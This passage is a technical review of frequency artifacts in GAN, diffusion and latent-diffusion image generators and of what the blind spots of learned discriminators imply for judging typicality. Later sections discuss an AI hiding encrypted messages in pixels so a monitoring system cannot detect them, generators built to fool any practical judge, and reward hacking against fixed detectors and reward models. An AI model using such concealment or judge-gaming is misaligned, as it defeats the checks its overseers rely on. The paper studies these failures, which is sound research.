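If a weak discriminator were the only cause of spectral artifacts, generators trained without a discriminator, such as diffusion models, should be free of them, and better discriminators, such as those built on pretrained networks, should remove them.

Whether a different generator or a stronger discriminator avoids the problem depends on the fault. Periodic patterns, such as checkerboards or grids, add power at a few regularly spaced frequencies, while missing detail lowers power across a range of frequencies. These faults have different causes, and an image can have both.

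### Diffusion models that train without a discriminator

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Its training mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε,

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where a is close to 1 for a nearly clean image and close to 0 for nearly pure noise. The network receives xₜ and estimates the noise, and the usual loss is the squared difference between the estimate and ε. The network is often a U-Net, which shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them again, so it has upsampling layers just as a GAN's generator does.

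*Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. The researchers averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each model. Four of the diffusion models work directly on pixels. The fifth, Latent Diffusion, works on compressed images and uses a separate decoder trained partly against a discriminator.

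| Generators | Discriminator in training | Grid in the spectrum | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five GANs | Yes | Clear | Too strong in four of the five |
| Four pixel diffusion models | No | Almost none | Too weak |
| Latent Diffusion | For the decoder only | Visible, but fainter than in GANs | A rise like that of GANs, but a tendency to be too weak |

The GAN without excess high frequencies was a version of StyleGAN2 that adds noise to images during training. It still produced a grid, so correcting the spectral profile doesn't necessarily remove periodic patterns.

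Ricker and colleagues see the difference between pixel and latent diffusion as support for blaming the discriminator. The comparison shows that upsampling layers by themselves don't necessarily leave a grid. But the networks also differ in other ways. A U-Net also passes full-resolution feature maps directly to its output side, so fine detail doesn't have to go through the upsampling layers.

The loss may matter as well. Squared error on the image allowed a checkerboard in Schwarz's generator test, but pixel diffusion models apply squared error to the estimated noise. By the formula above, an error of e in the implied clean image corresponds to an error of e · √(a/(1 − a)) in the estimated noise. When the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the factor √(a/(1 − a)) is about 100. A checkerboard with a strength of 0.01 then produces a noise error of about 1, as large as the noise the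 network has to estimate. This could explain why these models learn to avoid faint patterns without a discriminator, but nobody has tested it by changing only the loss.

GLIDE, a diffusion model that works on pixels and has no adversarially trained decoder, may be an exception. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) reports strong spectral peaks in GLIDE's images and much weaker ones in images from two other pixel models, ADM and DALL·E 2. If GLIDE's peaks come from its network, a generator can leave a periodic pattern without being trained against a discriminator.

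They could also come from its training data. Corvi and colleagues found a regular pattern in images from two diffusion models and traced it to the bedroom photographs the models had trained on, which were all JPEG files at quality 75. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the models had learned to reproduce the block pattern. Images from the same kinds of models trained on ImageNet, where the pattern is barely visible, didn't have it. A generator that copies compression traces is matching its training photographs, so a periodic pattern is an error only if those photographs lack it. Ricker's comparison allows for this because it compares every generator's images with the bedroom photographs themselves.

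### Too little detail, for a different reason

Pixel diffusion models are trained without a discriminator, so a discriminator can't be the cause of their missing high frequencies. Ricker and colleagues tracked the spectrum of images from ADM, one such model, through 1,000 denoising steps. The spectrum was closest to that of photographs about ten steps before the end, when the images were still visibly noisy. The last steps then removed too much high-frequency content.

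The suspected cause of diffusion models' shortfall at high frequencies is the weighting of the loss. The final denoising steps determine the fine detail and are also the hardest to learn, because the network has to pick out a tiny amount of noise from an almost clean image. The usual loss weights every step equally, while the objective best suited to maximizing the likelihood of the training images gives far more weight to the final steps. ADM, which includes a small amount of that objective in its loss, reproduced high frequencies better than the original diffusion model, which doesn't include it, but ADM's images still had too little power there. Using more steps to generate each image also reduced the shortfall.

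A generator can neglect weak high frequencies whenever its training signal, whether from a discriminator or a fixed formula, gives them little weight. These errors are also detectable. When Ricker and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 for each generator, it separated that generator's images from photographs almost perfectly, for diffusion models as well as GANs.

GANs and diffusion models nevertheless leave different traces in their images. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of photographs, a classifier trained on all five GANs detected only 26% of the diffusion images, while one trained on all five diffusion models detected 94% of the GAN images. Ricker and colleagues suggest that GAN images contain subtle errors that diffusion images share, as well as conspicuous patterns of their own, and that a classifier trained on GAN images learns the conspicuous patterns first.

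Missing detail is still a problem in later models. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images generated by thirteen text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025 and tested them on photographs. Generated high-frequency detail and texture were worse substitutes for real ones than generated low frequencies and overall shape were, and the newer models were generally worse sources of training data. But all images were first reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, so the test is weak evidence about the finest patterns.

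### What an autoencoder does to a photograph

Most recent image generators use latent diffusion. An autoencoder first learns to compress images and restore them. Its encoder might turn a 512 by 512 pixel colour image into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The diffusion model learns to produce such grids, called latents, and the decoder upsamples them to pixels. The decoder usually trains with three losses: the difference between the restored image and the original, the difference between their features in a pretrained network, and a discriminator's scores for small patches.

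The decoder's upsampling determines the frequencies of the periodic pattern. Corvi and colleagues compared three latent diffusion models. Two of them enlarge the latent grid by a factor of 4, and their images had spectral peaks at multiples of 1/4 of a cycle per pixel. The third enlarges it by a factor of 8, and its images had peaks at multiples of 1/8. Mandelli and colleagues studied a more recent collection of generators and found peaks in the average spectrum of each one, though the spacing varied.

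An experiment in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* measures the autoencoder's contribution separately. It concerns inpainting, in which a model replaces one region of a photograph. Latent diffusion sends the whole photograph through the autoencoder, so even the background that nobody asked to change comes out slightly different. The study measured how far the background's spectrum had moved from the original:

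| Processing | Spectral distance from the original | Share of the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 17.9 | 97.3% |
| Also running the denoiser, with the background latents held fixed | 18.2 | 98.9% |
| Complete inpainting with Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 18.4 | 100% |
| Complete inpainting, then restoring the original background pixels | 0 | 0% |

This is direct evidence that the autoencoder can create a spectral difference without any generated content. But the 97.3% applies only to the background, where the denoiser has nothing new to produce, so we can't conclude that the decoder causes 97% of the spectral errors in a wholly generated image.

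The change is large enough to mislead detectors. One detector flagged 1% of untouched photographs, but 91% of them after they passed through the autoencoder. It flagged only 11% of inpainted images whose original backgrounds had been restored, even though these contained generated material. Given one original and one inpainted background, a linear classifier using only the spectral profile could also tell which was which 94% of the time.

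The study reports both grid-like peaks and weaker high frequencies in these images. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of high frequencies when three inpainting models reconstruct real image patches.

The loss of detail follows from compression. Suppose the latent doesn't record whether a fine detail has the value +1 or −1, and both are equally likely. A decoder that outputs 0 always has a squared error of 1, while one that guesses +1 or −1 at random has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Squared error therefore favours 0, and the detail disappears. An adversarial loss would favour a guess, because photographs contain detail and a discriminator could tell them from a smooth patch. The two losses conflict, so even a good discriminator might not restore all the missing power.

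Less compression should then leave a weaker trace, and a comparison of four inpainting methods fits this. The background changed most with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which keeps four numbers per latent position, and less with FLUX.1, which keeps 16. It didn't change with RePaint, which works on pixels. One detector's accuracy fell in the same order, from 95% to 88% to 55%. With so few methods compared, other differences between them could have contributed to these results.

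The round-trip experiment therefore places the fault in the autoencoder, but it can't show which part is responsible because it tests compression, upsampling and the discriminator's weak correction together. Separating their effects would require training otherwise identical decoders with and without the discriminator and comparing the grids they produce.

Results from detectors raise the same difficulty. The detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) distinguished photographs from the images of every latent diffusion model almost perfectly, and did worst on two generators that both work on pixels. This suggests that it relies on traces left by the latent models' decoders. But it also did well on Imagen 3, which descends from pixel-based models, and on two GANs without such a decoder. The paper suggests that particular upsampling traces and the mix of recent training images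 both matter, but does not test this.

### A trace that belongs to one decoder

In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) tested how far a trace carries over from one decoder to another. If the architecture alone determined the trace, two decoders with the same layers should leave the same one.

An image from a latent diffusion model has already come out of the model's decoder, so encoding and decoding it again changes it very little, whereas a photograph changes more. Pandey measured this change by comparing the image's features before and after the round trip, using DINOv3, a large pretrained image network. An image counts as generated if its features change less than those of 95% of comparable photographs. The method needs no training on generated images.

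Pandey applied this test to 200 images from each generator, first with the generator's own decoder and then with a closely related one. The photographs had been reduced to the same size as the generated images.

| Generator | Detected with its own decoder | Detected with a near-identical decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5% | 21.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% | 26.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0% | 16.0% |
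| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 7.0% |

When Pandey cropped the photographs instead of shrinking them, the near-identical decoders detected 16.5% to 42% of the images, and the exact decoder was still the best of the eight tested for all four generators. The result for Stable Diffusion XL is less secure than the others because Pandey had predicted that the first version of its autoencoder would work, and found the matching version only after that prediction failed.

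The Stable Diffusion 2 decoder started as a copy of the original Stable Diffusion decoder and was then trained further. The layers are the same, so the different detection rates must come from the learned weights. This agrees with the evidence from audio, where the architecture fixed the positions of the spectral peaks and the learned filters determined their heights.

Pandey's score, however, responds to anything that makes an image stable under a particular decoder, rather than measuring a spectrum. Periodic patterns, missing detail and other regularities may all contribute to this stability. The score was no better than chance on BigGAN, which has no autoencoder but does leave spectral artifacts. A decoder trace therefore differs from the GAN patterns described earlier, even if upsampling contributes to both. The trace is also fragile. A mild blur, or one resize followed by JPEG compression,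 reduced the performance of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points.

### GANs whose discriminators use pretrained features

The second prediction is that a better discriminator should remove the artifacts. A discriminator can use the features of a network already trained on a huge collection of images. The pretrained network stays fixed, and only small layers on top of it learn to tell real from generated images. Kumari's group improved StyleGAN2's FID by adding such a discriminator.

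GANs that use pretrained features in their discriminators can have a low FID and still produce frequency artifacts. Two of the five GANs in Ricker's comparison, ProjectedGAN and a variant of it, are of this kind. They had the lowest FIDs of all ten generators, 1.52 and 1.43, but their spectra had a grid and too much power at high frequencies. Corvi and colleagues also found regular patterns in images from StyleGAN-T and GALIP, two text-to-image GANs of the same kind.

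Pretrained features can't help a discriminator detect frequencies that resizing has already removed. StyleGAN-T's discriminator resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before extracting features. For an image 512 pixels wide, this removes everything above about 44% of the Nyquist frequency, including the finest checkerboards. Features that are good at recognising objects may also be insensitive to a faint pattern, because the pattern doesn't change what the image shows. These GANs show that pretrained features aren't enough on their own, but not how well such a discriminator would do with full-resolution images.

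### Adding a discriminator to pixel diffusion

The strongest evidence against a general blind spot for high frequencies comes from Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*. They took two finished text-to-image models that work directly on pixels, DeCo and PixelGen, and trained them further with a discriminator. Before this training, both models produced images with too little fine detail.

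In each training step, the model receives a photograph mixed with noise and predicts the clean image. The discriminator scores the prediction, and its score is added to the original loss with a weight of 0.1. Lin and colleagues applied this extra loss only when the noise was low enough for the layout of the image to be settled. In the main DeCo experiment, the photograph had to make up at least 53% of the mixture.

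The discriminator uses features from four depths of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2 divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the discriminator scores each patch separately. Lin and colleagues shrank the 512-pixel images only to 504 pixels, the next lower multiple of 14, so the discriminator received almost all of their fine detail. In the main DeCo experiment, the discriminator also received the text prompt.

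For comparison, they trained each model for the same length of time without the discriminator. They then measured the share of power in the spectral profile that lay in the upper half of the frequencies, from 0.25 to 0.5 cycles per pixel.

| Model | High-frequency share without discriminator | With discriminator | FID without | FID with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCo | 2.1% | 3.9% | 33.27 | 28.59 |
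| PixelGen | 3.9% | 6.4% | 33.94 | 33.20 |

Before the discriminator was added, the power in DeCo's images fell with frequency at an exponent of 2.59. With the discriminator, the exponent was 2.24, close to the 2.19 of the photographs used for comparison. The discriminator led the model to strengthen the high frequencies even though they initially held only about a fiftieth of the power. Discriminators can therefore correct a weak part of the spectrum under the right conditions.

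Adding any kind of detail would also have changed the exponent, so Lin and colleagues tried an ordinary sharpening filter on DeCo's images. The filter brought the exponent to 2.23 but improved FID only to 32.3. The discriminator had evidently added more realistic detail than the filter did. The exponent is also an unreliable measure of realism on its own, because a simple filter can match it without making the images much more realistic.

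On DeCo, a loss that used pretrained features without a discriminator also added high frequencies, but FID got slightly worse, at 34.14, and the images lost colour and contrast. Pretrained features alone therefore don't explain the improvement. PixelGen's version without a discriminator already used a loss of this kind, which the adversarial loss replaced, so that comparison shows the effect of replacing one loss with another.

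The role of the discriminator's pretrained features is less clear. Two discriminators trained from scratch left DeCo's FID roughly unchanged, between 32.5 and 33.5, while those with pretrained features lowered it to between 28.6 and 31.0. One of the two trained from scratch, a StyleGAN discriminator, worked at 256 pixels, so it could hardly have detected errors in the upper half of the frequencies. The other is a fairer comparison because it evaluates patches at full resolution. But Lin and colleagues report no spectra for either, so a discriminator trained from scratch might have restored some high frequencies without improving FID.

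The task was also easier than a GAN's, because the model didn't have to learn everything through the discriminator. It had already finished its ordinary training, it was given a partly visible photograph, and the original loss still kept the overall image right.

Lin and colleagues measured average spectra, FID and several scores of image quality, but didn't test whether a classifier could still separate their images from photographs, and no one else has trained a new classifier to do so. That test matters because training with Jung and Keuper's spectral discriminator matched the average spectral profile closely, but didn't make 256-pixel images hard to detect.

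Periodic patterns are also hard to detect in the spectral profile, because it averages over all directions. A discriminator that processes separate patches could introduce such a pattern, as uneven gradients from strided convolutions did in some GANs. One could check for this by looking for peaks at the patch spacing in the two-dimensional spectrum. The study shows that a discriminator can restore missing high frequencies, but not yet that it can remove a grid.

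### The same idea with a frozen decoder

Lin and colleagues also added adversarial training to two latent diffusion models, SANA and PixArt-α, while keeping their decoders fixed. This time the high frequencies did not recover. Their share of the power rose only from 2.2% to 2.3% for SANA and fell from 2.1% to 1.9% for PixArt-α. The exponents moved further from that of photographs, rising from 2.54 to 2.80 for SANA and from 2.72 to 2.86 for PixArt-α.

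A fixed decoder limits what the discriminator can achieve. In latent diffusion, the Jacobian J of the image with respect to the generator's parameters includes the decoder. If changing the latent barely changes the fine detail in the decoded image, the generator receives only a weak signal to change that detail, even if the discriminator gives a good direction for changing the image.

Lin and colleagues made changes of matched size to pixels and to PixArt-α's latents. The high-frequency response was 3.5 to 11 times weaker when the change passed through the decoder. Encoding and decoding real photographs also raised their exponent from about 2.19 to 2.48 and removed about 37% of their high-frequency power. That is roughly half of the gap between photographs and PixArt-α's images before adversarial training, so the denoiser probably also contributes to the missing detail.

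Here the generator can't easily respond, so a blind spot in the discriminator isn't needed to explain the failure. The comparison with pixel diffusion is complicated, though, because the discriminators behind these spectra judged the latents and were copies of the diffusion models' own architectures, not DINOv2. Lin and colleagues also tried the DINOv2 discriminator on PixArt-α's decoded images, but reported no spectrum for that version. Its FID rose from 33.70 to 34.25, and the share of real photographs with a similar generated image fell from 43% to 19%. The decoder's weak response is well supported, but the difference between the discriminators could account for part of the failure.

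## What the blind spots imply for learned judges of typicality

When a discriminator can no longer separate generated images from photographs, the generator has been tested only against the functions that discriminator can compute. The same limit applies to any learned judge, meaning a trained model whose score is used to decide whether an output counts as realistic, typical or acceptable.

### What passing a limited judge proves

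Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out what such a test can show. Take a family F of functions that turn an image into a number between 0 and 1, such as all discriminators with a given architecture. The distance that this family can measure between photographs, with distribution p, and generated images, with distribution q, is

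d_F(p, q) = max over f in F of | E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(x)] |

The distance d_F is the largest gap between a function's average on photographs and its average on generated images, taken over all functions in the family F. If F contains every possible function of this kind, d_F is the total variation distance, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. But d_F can be zero for distributions that differ if F contains only neural networks of limited size.

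Images with just two pixels, a and b, show why. Suppose the photographs are (0, 1) and (1, 0), equally often, and the generated images are (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. Each pixel averages 1/2 in both sets, so every weighted sum of the pixels also has the same average in both. A family of linear functions therefore gives a distance of 0, even though the two sets have no image in common. Adding the function |a − b|, which measures the strength of the highest frequency, raises the distance to 1, the largest possible value.

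A judge of limited size can also miss a lack of variety. Arora and colleagues consider a generator that has stored m photographs and outputs one of them at random. For a single fixed function, the average over m photographs differs from the true average by roughly 1/√m. A network with P parameters can compute only a limited number of essentially different functions, and once m reaches about P/ε², the averages for all of them are within ε of their true values. No discriminator of that size can then separate the stored collection from the full distribution by more than ε. Giving the discriminator more photographs doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

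For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, P/ε² is 100 million photographs, not counting a constant and a logarithmic factor. An ordinary training set is much smaller, so the result doesn't show that a GAN could pass by storing one.

A more demanding distance creates the opposite problem. The Wasserstein distance takes F to be all functions whose outputs at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. Arora and colleagues drew two batches of points from the same high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, scaled so that a typical point lies at a distance of about 1 from the centre. The Wasserstein distance between the two stays above 1 unless the batches are impractically large, so even a perfect generator would seem to fail.

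Arora and colleagues also proved that a generator can succeed against the discriminator without matching the photographs. If a small generator network can produce any single image, then against a mixture of roughly P/ε² such networks, again ignoring a logarithmic factor, no discriminator with P parameters can do much better than outputting 1/2 for every image. The proof makes no assumption about the photographs, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a generator, and the construction uses switching units that convolutional GANs don't have.

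These theorems don't explain the spectral artifact. A generator that replays photographs gives every image a perfect spectrum and lacks only variety, but a spectral artifact is a flaw in the images themselves, and very small functions can detect it. Jung and Keuper's spectral discriminator had 47 parameters for 64-pixel images. The ordinary discriminator was far larger, so its size can't explain why it missed the artifact. For a real GAN, the relevant family F is the set of functions that training actually reaches, which can be much smaller than the set the architecture allows.

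### Larger judges and better-matched judges

A bigger judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the one behind SSD-GAN) uses an idea from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can tell from a truly random one. If it stretches 100 random bits to 200, it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so its output is far from uniform, but nobody can detect this in a reasonable time.

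Sitan Chen and colleagues built such a function into a small neural network with a fixed number of layers. If a simple type of pseudorandom generator exists, as cryptographers widely believe, the network's output is far from its target in Wasserstein distance, but no discriminator of practical size and smoothness can detect the difference. They also tested a candidate construction, and a discriminator trained by standard methods failed to distinguish the construction's output from uniform noise.

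No judge of practical size can therefore certify every possible generator. But the generator behind this result was designed to deceive, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces one like it.

Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) responded to Arora's result in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* by showing that a judge only has to recognise the wrong distributions its generator can produce. For generators that output Gaussian distributions, a family of single ReLU units is enough. If the Gaussians are equally spread in all directions, the gap these units measure is at least about 1/√d of the Wasserstein distance, where d is the number of pixels. For 10,000 pixels, the gap could understate the difference by a factor of about 100, but it can't be zero unless the distributions match. For generators whose layers can all be inverted, a special discriminator with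 one more layer than the generator is enough.

The guarantee depends on knowing the generator's family and designing the judge for it. The proofs also assume that some generator in the family matches the real data exactly, which the upsampling in a real GAN may prevent. Bai and colleagues note that a well-trained discriminator can often still separate a GAN's output from real data. They take this as a sign that training hasn't fully minimized the distance and suspect the optimization more than the size of the networks, which fits the spectral artifacts well.

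### Training a fresh classifier as a test

Since a GAN's own discriminator may have settled at 1/2 too early, a better check is to train a new one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect equal numbers of real and generated examples and label them.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
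4. Measure its accuracy on the test examples.
5. Work out how likely that accuracy would be if the two distributions were identical.

If the two distributions are identical, a classifier's accuracy on n test examples varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 10,000 test images, an accuracy above about 50.8% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 200 images, the number Schwarz and colleagues used, the threshold is about 55.8%.

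Accuracy above the threshold is strong evidence that the distributions differ, but accuracy below it is much weaker evidence that they match, because the test can miss a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the chance of detecting one. If a classifier's true accuracy is 51%, the test detects the difference about 64% of the time with 10,000 test examples, but only about 16% of the time with 1,000. Images used for testing can't also be used for training, so a more flexible classifier, which needs more training data, leaves fewer for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that counting right and wrong answers discards information, because an image the classifier barely gets right counts as much as one it classifies correctly with high confidence.

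A GAN's discriminator is supposed to judge typicality, but Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that it may have overfitted to particular artifacts of its generator and become a poor test.

They applied the procedure to DCGANs of several sizes, trained on images of bedrooms and faces for between 1 and 200 passes through the data. Every test they tried on pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good or bad the images looked. They attribute this to checkerboard artifacts, which they noticed at about the same time as Odena and colleagues.

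A judge's blind spot is a fault only if the feature it misses matters for the purpose at hand. A perfect score for every GAN was useless for choosing among them, so Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran all the images through a network pretrained on ImageNet and gave the tests its features instead. They deliberately replaced a judge that detected the artifact with one that mostly didn't, because they wanted to measure how natural the images looked. The new tests ranked the GANs, and the researchers thought the rankings could help in choosing between models.

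### The strong reading: a score certifies only what the judge weighs

On the most worrying interpretation, a high score from a learned judge is no evidence that an output is typical in features that have little effect on the score. A system that relies on such a judge to keep its outputs typical could then be producing outputs that are atypical in ways nobody has checked.

This bears on a proposal in AI safety, discussed by Taylor et al. (2016) in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, to give AI systems "conservative concepts". Their example is a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make one. It should make a fairly average screwdriver, but if it looks for the cheapest object its classifier accepts, it might make an extremely tiny one, because nothing in the examples ruled that out. A concept that admits only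 the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set, however, would prevent it from making anything new.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a website about AI alignment, gives a numerical version in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple but admits far fewer cases, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" admits fewer still. The article then describes a hypothetical system that has to make a burrito after being shown five burritos and five other things. None of the five burritos was poisonous, so a conservative concept should exclude poisoned ones without anyone having to list every poison.

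Taylor et al. note that GANs are an obvious way to attempt this, since one network makes objects and another compares them with real examples. They worry that the comparison could be too strict, because a system might detect differences far smaller than any it can control. For instance, it might not have access to the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers. Some GANs do have this problem, such as those whose upsampling cannot produce the finest patterns.

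The spectral artifacts add the opposite problem, a comparison that is too lenient. The discriminator trains on thousands of photographs without a checkerboard, much as the burrito maker gets five burritos without poison. It also sees the flawed images throughout training, labelled as generated, whereas nobody would show the burrito maker every poison. If a judge can fail to exclude a regular pattern under those conditions, relying on one to exclude flaws it has never seen seems optimistic.

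Taylor et al. also describe a case in which no judge could succeed. One system draws pictures of cats, and another checks them for messages hidden in the last binary digit of each pixel's value. In a picture with no message, those digits would be random. If the first system encrypts its messages with a third party's public key, they look random too, and the second system can't detect them even if it is more intelligent than the first. This is a practical counterpart to Sitan Chen's theorem, and it also needs a generator that hides something on purpose.

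One remedy Taylor et al. consider is to compare objects only on their important features. This would solve the problem with the paint, and it resembles Lopez-Paz and Oquab's use of pretrained features. But a judge designed this way can't detect anything unusual outside those features. Taylor et al. also warn that the network that picks out the features may itself accept strange objects as typical.

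### The deflationary reading: faint flaws that engineers can fix

Another view is that spectral artifacts are too faint to matter and so imply little about judges in general. Wang and colleagues sorted generated images by how strongly their classifier rated them as fake. For most generators, the images rated most fake looked no worse than the others. The rating was linked to visible quality only for BigGAN and StarGAN, and the link was weak. Lopez-Paz and Oquab obtained perfect detection scores for good and bad DCGANs alike, which also suggests that detectability and quality are largely separate.

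Arora and colleagues suggest that a limited judge might be good enough. If the visual part of the brain is comparable to a network of moderate size, images that pass a discriminator of that size will look realistic to people, even if the generator hasn't learned the true distribution.

Interpolation, spectral discriminators and pretrained features have each reduced some of the artifacts. Most GANs also stop training before the generator fully fools the discriminator, so the discriminator may still be able to detect the artifacts that remain. This objection doesn't apply to Schwarz's experiment with adjustable pixels, in which the discriminator ended up rating flawed copies as about equally likely to be real or fake.

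This view is right about portraits, where a faint grid harms nobody. But the flaw is harmless because people happen to be insensitive to it. The discriminator did not distinguish harmless flaws from harmful ones. A small difference can also be dangerous, as when one of two otherwise identical burritos contains a trace of poison. Researchers developed the engineering fixes after examining the spectrum and finding the pattern, so these fixes don't help with a flaw nobody has thought to measure.

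### The middle reading: several judges, with one kept out of training

A practical compromise is to combine judges of different designs and keep at least one out of training. Under the distance defined by Arora and colleagues, if one judge covers the family F₁ and another covers F₂, together they measure the larger of the two distances. Adding a judge therefore can't weaken the combined test, but it doesn't help if the new judge misses the same flaws. In the two-pixel example, any number of linear judges would still measure 0, while the function |a − b| detects the difference.

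This calculation assumes a separate result from each judge. But training usually adds the scores together, so a large gain from one judge can outweigh a loss from another.

Developers can guard against outputs tailored to the judges used in training by keeping another judge out of training. They can freeze this judge or train it afresh on the new outputs. A frozen judge can miss flaws that a retrained one finds, as happened with Jung and Keuper's spectral classifiers. Either kind becomes less useful if developers keep choosing models by its score, because they are then optimizing against it.

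### Leftover flaws and exploited flaws

Concerns about conservative concepts mainly involve optimization. Arbital warns that a powerful system could search out any loophole in what counts as conservative. Untrained generators already produce the checkerboard, so it is weaker evidence for this concern than it first appears. Training failed to remove the pattern, but didn't introduce it as a way to raise the discriminator's score.

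Leftover and exploited flaws both show that the judge is insensitive to something, but an exploited flaw also shows that the optimizer is using that insensitivity. Tracking a flaw through training shows which kind it is. A leftover flaw is there at the start and stays the same or shrinks, while an exploited one grows as the judge's score rises.

GANs also differ from the screwdriver example in having only one goal. Taylor et al. quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that an optimizer often pushes variables to extreme values if its objective doesn't depend on them. This happens when changing them improves something the objective does include. A tiny screwdriver is cheaper, so shrinking it helps a system that is also meant to save money. A stronger checkerboard doesn't improve the generator's objective in a GAN, which may be why the pattern stays faint.

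GAN generators do exploit discriminators that can't adapt, as BigGAN's did when Brock and colleagues froze its discriminator. In ordinary training, the discriminator would have learned to reject the poor images that fooled it. A fixed judge can't learn, so it should be easier to exploit. Two recent experiments trained image generators against fixed judges, and both checked the results with judges not used in training.

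### Rewarding a model for passing detectors

*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses detectors of generated images as a reward, in order to remove the smooth skin and oily shine that make many generated portraits look artificial. In this system, a language model expands a short prompt, and a diffusion model, FLUX.1-dev, turns the longer prompt into an image.

The reward has three parts. Forensic-Chat, a detector built on a vision-language model, gives a probability that the image is real, based on visible signs such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural blur. OmniAID, a second detector, responds to less visible traces, including frequency artifacts and unusual noise. The third part measures how well the image fits the prompt, so that the model can't gain realism by ignoring the request.

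For each prompt, the system makes several attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. An attempt's advantage is

A = Σₖ (rₖ − meanₖ) / sdₖ

where rₖ is its score from judge k, and the mean and standard deviation come from the scores in the same batch. This puts the three judges on the same scale. Ye and colleagues trained the language model first and then the diffusion model. They scored only fully denoised images, because the detectors had not been trained on the blurry ones that shortened runs produce and would have judged them unreliably.

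The table shows the average scores on their benchmark, which uses captions from 1,000 photographs. Higher scores mean more realistic pictures. In the last row, the language model GPT-5 had to choose the more realistic of two pictures, one generated and one a photograph.

| Judge | Used in training? | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen | RealGen with prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Yes | 40.91 | 70.59 | 80.84 |
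| OmniAID | Yes | 21.32 | 37.85 | 47.20 |
| Effort, another detector | No | 14.85 | 31.71 | 38.35 |
| GPT-5, scoring single images | No | 43.03 | 92.79 | 96.73 |
| GPT-5, share of wins against photographs | No | 12.61% | 43.41% | 50.15% |

The unseen judges rated the images as improved, so the model had learned more than how to fool two particular detectors. A comparison with other rewards supports this. Training the same model on PickScore or HPSv2.1, which predict what people like, lowered its Effort score to 12.75 and 11.46, and raised its win rate against photographs to only 22.96% and 19.12%. Optimizing against a fixed judge can evidently produce real gains, at least in a short run of about 230 steps.

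This is weaker evidence that the images have become typical photographs. The detector Effort rated them only about 32% likely to be real on average, or 38% with rewritten prompts. The benchmark also doesn't include a detector retrained on RealGen's own images, and that kind of retraining exposed the remaining flaws in GANs with corrected spectra.

The unseen judges could also have been more independent. Two of the three measures come from GPT-5. Effort and OmniAID both build on large pretrained vision models, so they may miss the same things. GPT-5 gave near-perfect scores to the same pictures that Effort scored low, which shows how much two judges of realism can differ.

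It is unclear whether the prompt rewriter is an improvement or an exploit. It learned to add requests for imperfections and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". Casual photographs have such features, so this may be a sensible way to get a realistic picture. But it could also steer the system towards the styles that detectors are most likely to classify as real, regardless of what the user wanted.

### Rewards that miss distorted objects

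Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for exploitation directly. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro with one of three rewards, or with the first two combined:

- HPS predicts which images people prefer.
- GDino uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present.
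- ORM asks a vision-language model whether the image matches the prompt.

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, during which the researchers also tracked several other scores. Training on each reward mostly improved the scores most similar to it. With HPS, images became more vivid and then oversaturated, they depicted the requested objects less accurately, and the scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. With GDino or ORM, images became simple scenes centred on an object, and their scores for beauty and human preference fell. These flaws grew as the reward rose, which is a sign of reward exploitation.

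Under every reward, the model also produced impossible objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a "systematic blind spot" and tested it with 202 pairs of images, one clean and one containing such an error. A judge that ignored the errors would score the clean image higher about half the time. Counting ties as half, HPS scored it higher in 53% of pairs, GDino in 58% and ORM in 56%. GDino and ORM gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs. MANIQA, a measure of image quality, scored the clean image higher in only 39% of pairs, so it tended to rate the damaged one higher.

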